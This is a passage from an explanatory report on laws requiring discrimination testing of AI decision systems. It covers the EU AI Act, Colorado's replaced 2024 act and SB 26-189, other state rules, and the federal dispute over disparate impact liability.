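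The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but deployers hold much of the necessary data. Barcelona Activa knew whom it had shortlisted and TalentClue knew how its platform ranked them, so neither could have explained a disparity alone. The agency also did not systematically collect employers' decisions about the people it shortlisted, so it would have had trouble noticing an employer that always rejected women.

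Small organisations can also take a long time to collect enough data to detect a disparity. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each sex a month and shortlists 10% of men and 8% of women, so that the women's rate is 80% of the men's. It would typically need about 16 months of data before the gap became statistically significant. A vendor that combined results from 20 such employers could have enough data in under a month, though it would also need to look for disparities that do not show in the combined totals. Applicants continue to lose interviews during monitoring, so monitoring cannot replace tests before release.

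## Laws on advance testing and the dispute over disparate impact

As of December 2026, few laws require a company to test a system for discrimination before using it on people. Colorado replaced the most ambitious American law of this kind before companies had to comply with it, and the European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. The US federal government has also stopped enforcing disparate impact rules, which had given many companies a legal reason to test, though private lawsuits and state laws remain.

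### Colorado's first law

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, credit and health care. The law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its definition of algorithmic discrimination, quoted in IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act*, covered unlawful "differential treatment or impact" and so included both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

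Reasonable care is a vague standard, so the legislature listed steps a company could take to be presumed to have met it. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and check each system for discrimination every year. It also had to notify people, let them correct their data and offer an appeal. Developers had to supply the information deployers needed for their assessments. Both had to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

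Attorney General Phil Weiser, one of the officials responsible for the law, called it "really problematic" in August 2025, according to a complaint that xAI (2026), Elon Musk's AI company, later filed against him. That August, the legislature postponed the law's duties from February to June 2026.

xAI sued in April 2026, before the new date arrived. It argued that building an AI model is an "expressive act" that the First Amendment protects, JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported. In its view, the state was forcing developers to build official opinions into their products. This argument is easier to accept for a chatbot's essay on politics than for a score that ranks job applicants. Employers also express themselves when they reject someone, and the law has long forbidden them to do so because of race.

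Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. This was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 presidential order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). xAI and the attorney general then both asked for a pause, so the court suspended enforcement without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) allows xAI to renew its challenge within 28 days of the final rules and also covers any legislation that replaces the 2024 act.

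### Colorado's replacement

The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, with one vote against it in the Senate and six in the House. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | Nothing beyond existing discrimination law |
| Before use | Risk programme and impact assessment | Technical documents from the developer, and a public notice |
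| During use | Annual review for discrimination | Three years of records |
| After an unfavourable decision | Correction, and an appeal to a person if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |

Suppose an employer's software ranks an accountant 40th of 50 applicants and the employer rejects her. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the employer to have already posted a notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days, the employer must explain in plain language what part the software played and how she can learn the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. If the tool credited her with two years of experience instead of twelve, she can have that corrected, but not the score itself, because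 the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. If she gets a human review, the reviewer must be able to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the software's output.

These rights may help an applicant harmed by a factual mistake. They do not let her see how the software ranked anyone else, so they are unlikely to reveal a disparity between groups. The act also leaves out some systems described in earlier sections. It excludes advertising, so it would not cover the job advertisement that reached fewer women. It also exempts most decisions by health-care providers, other than employment decisions. A Colorado hospital using software like the one that underestimated Black patients' needs would therefore owe its patients little more than a general notice.

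Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's experience with its audit law suggests that such a small operation will find few violations.

The act's provisions on liability may do more to prevent discrimination than its notice requirements. They leave existing discrimination claims intact and require courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. They also void contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, which gives a developer a reason to check its tool for bias before selling it. But the developer is liable only when customers use the tool as intended, and a rejected applicant still has to bring the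 case.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected that the legislature had removed the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) also criticised the exemptions and the lack of an individual right to sue. It noted that the repeal might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. But in October, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) still described enforcement as suspended.

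### The argument over Colorado's rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. He published a draft in August 2026, revised it in October and held a hearing on 26 October. According to Byte Back (2026), the August draft set standards for meaningful human review and for deciding when software "materially influences" a decision, the test that determines whether the act applies.

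The revised draft presumes such influence if the decision-maker saw the software's output and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who studies an application and rejects it for her own reasons may just happen to agree with the software. The objection is fair, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter reviewed the application independently. Without a presumption, employers would decide for themselves whether the law covered them. Employers in New York already do this, and very few have published an audit.

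The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations," a promise that does not bind him later. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology companies, banks and other businesses made similar complaints about timing at the hearing.

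EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. EPIC and two consumer groups had earlier asked the attorney general to require risk assessments before deployment. Such a rule would restore part of what the legislature had just repealed, so companies would probably challenge it in court.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act is much closer to what advocates of testing before release want. Its high-risk category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Developers of these systems must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout each system's life. They must also test each system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, which should discourage them from choosing thresholds to fit the results.

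They also have to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the place and people the system is meant for. If a system keeps learning after release, the developer must limit the risk that the system's outputs will bias its later training, as in the policing example.

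But the law sets no maximum disparity, and for most stand-alone systems the developer judges its own compliance. In *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student paper from the University of Vienna, Deman (2026) argues that the act is best understood as product-safety law. It regulates technical bias, but courts still have to use Europe's older equality laws to decide whether a result is discriminatory. Deman also finds a gap in the act's treatment of emergent bias, which appears only once people use a system.

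These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to trouble producing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

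The delay will last longer for some systems. The duties will apply to a hiring tool put on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, which could encourage vendors to release early and avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Europe's separate requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights also takes effect in December 2027, while the permission to use sensitive data for bias tests already applies.

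### California, Illinois and Connecticut

California has two relevant sets of rules. The first, its privacy regulations on automated decisions, applies from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares these regulations with Colorado's act. The regulations cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only technology that substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if a trained person with authority to change the result reviews it properly. Where they do apply, businesses must explain the system in advance and let people either opt out of it or appeal to a person.

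An exception for hiring may encourage testing. An employer does not have to offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer would be unwise to rely on this exception without evidence that the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

The employment rules from California's civil rights regulator, which took effect in October 2025, give employers a more direct incentive to test. If an applicant sues over a hiring tool, the court can consider whether the employer tested it for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. The rules don't require testing, but an employer that never tested has a weaker defence.

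Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion or dismissal, or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. Employers must also disclose that they use AI for these decisions. The amendment leaves it to them to find out whether their tools discriminate.

The first duties under a new Connecticut law took effect on 1 October 2026. Mills reports that employers announcing mass layoffs must now state whether AI was involved. This disclosure could help workers and researchers learn where AI affects jobs, but the duty does not require employers to test AI systems.

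### How the federal government turned against disparate impact

The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in *Griggs* in 1971, based on its reading of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win by requiring the worker to prove that a practice had no business justification. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and required the employer to prove that its practice was job-related and necessary.

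In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. According to a Justice Department press release, the order claims that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. That overstates the law as courts have applied it, since employers have often won by justifying their practices.

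The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, then removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), the bureau reasoned that this statute, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not allow claims based on effects. Regulators had taken the opposite view for decades. Consumer advocates replied that intent will be especially hard to prove as lenders rely more on AI. The change could matter a great deal, because people interviewed by Black and colleagues said that regulators' examinations did more than lawsuits to make lenders test their models.

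### The argument that disparate impact causes discrimination

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's lawyers went further. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues roughly as follows:

1. Nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group.
2. An employer that can be liable for a disparity, whatever its motives, will watch its racial totals and adjust its decisions to keep them safe.
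3. Adjusting decisions because of race is itself discrimination.
4. The Constitution forbids the government to pressure employers into discriminating, just as it forbids the government to do so directly.
5. Disparate impact is therefore lawful only as a way to uncover practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination.

Its main example is a fire department promotion exam in New Haven, Connecticut. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit if it kept them, and then lost a lawsuit over that decision.

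The office proposes three limits. An employer would have to show only that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The person suing would have to prove that this particular practice caused the disparity, and identify an alternative that would work just as well, including on cost. The employer would win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable.

The last limit would defeat many claims about software. In the earlier search for a fairer model, the company chose one that was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the original. Under the office's reading, an applicant could not have won by citing that model.

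The first limit is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The office would presume that aptitude tests and high school diplomas are job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down those requirements in that case. The office replies that Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its new test suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the trial court had found no such intent.

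### The civil-rights reply

Former leaders of the EEOC, the agency that received the opinion, published a reply on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they point out that since 1964 Title VII has covered not only motives but also practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities because of a protected characteristic. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a separate opinion in the New Haven case that only one justice signed, even though the majority had already explained how the two prohibitions fit together.

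They also say the Justice Department offers no evidence that the doctrine pushes employers into race-based decisions. This is an important weakness because the whole argument depends on how employers behave. Some probably do watch their totals, as New Haven did. But an employer can also respond to a disparity by checking whether the test measures anything useful, and keep it if it does. Adjusting test scores by race, one obvious shortcut, is banned. The strength of the office's argument depends largely on how expensive it is to prove that a test is job-related. The office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation in the EEOC's guidelines for each type of study. This is a reasonable complaint about paperwork, but it could also be a reason to simplify the requirements.

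The former officials called disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights adds that such claims can also expose deliberate discrimination. If an applicant's claim about a model's effects goes forward, she can demand evidence and may discover that the model sorts people by race.

### What people can still sue over

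The Justice Department's opinion did not change any statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that it binds only the EEOC. Courts can adopt its reasoning or ignore it, and lawyers expect the administration to use it to ask the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. Until the Court or Congress acts, the following claims remain:

- **Employment.** Workers and applicants can still sue under Title VII over disparities by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can go to court even if the agency does nothing. Age claims come under a different statute, which the opinion expressly leaves aside, so it does not affect the age claims against Workday.
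- **Housing.** The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, though it stressed that a statistical disparity alone is not enough. SafeRent, the tenant-screening company, paid almost $2.3 million to settle a case that included such a claim. It also agreed to have outside experts validate its future scores.
- **State law.** States can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever federal agencies do. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, after accusing it of failing to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to start testing.

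People have much less protection under Title VI, which forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including many hospitals and schools. Private individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under that law since 2001, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules.

### What this does to the incentive to test

A change in the law can alter a vendor's decision about whether to test a hiring screen. In the earlier example, a $400,000 test cut the chance of a $10 million harm from 20% to 5%. If applicants sued in half of the cases where the harm occurred and always won, the test would save the vendor an expected $750,000 in damages (15% × 50% × $10 million), which is more than it costs. If courts adopted the Justice Department's reading and applicants then won only half of their lawsuits, the expected saving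 would fall to $375,000, and the vendor would do better to skip the test.

Courts have not adopted that reading, but some employers may already be acting as if the risk had fallen. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had sought broad audits in recent years (*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). That is an impression from a few consultants, and the trend began before the June opinion.

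The opinion may discourage companies from correcting a disparity even more than from looking for one. The office maintains that a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a company that trains a thousand models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap might be discriminating against applicants who would have passed under another model. The company could not safely act on what a test found, so some lawyers might advise against testing. Corrections would be less risky if companies could defend them on other grounds, such as replacing a target variable that measures the wrong thing. The makers of the hospital software could have justified their new target simply by showing that it identified sick patients better.

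Testing also does not guarantee that a company will act on the results. Upstart, an online lender, agreed to let a civil rights law firm examine its model. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants less often, and it proposed alternatives that would reduce the gap. Upstart adopted the firm's advice on how to test but refused to change the model, because the change would have made it less accurate. The firm considered the loss of accuracy too small to matter and thought a court would agree. A lender in the same position today has less reason to worry about a federal regulator, although a state or a borrower might still sue.

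A vendor that sells across the country still has good reasons to test. It cannot easily offer one product in Texas and another in California, where a record of careful testing would help its customers in court. Lawsuits are also slow. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that many decisions companies make now are unlikely to reach court before President Trump's term ends. An employer that stops testing in 2026 may have to defend its hiring tool without any record of how the tool treated people, under an administration that enforces disparate impact again.
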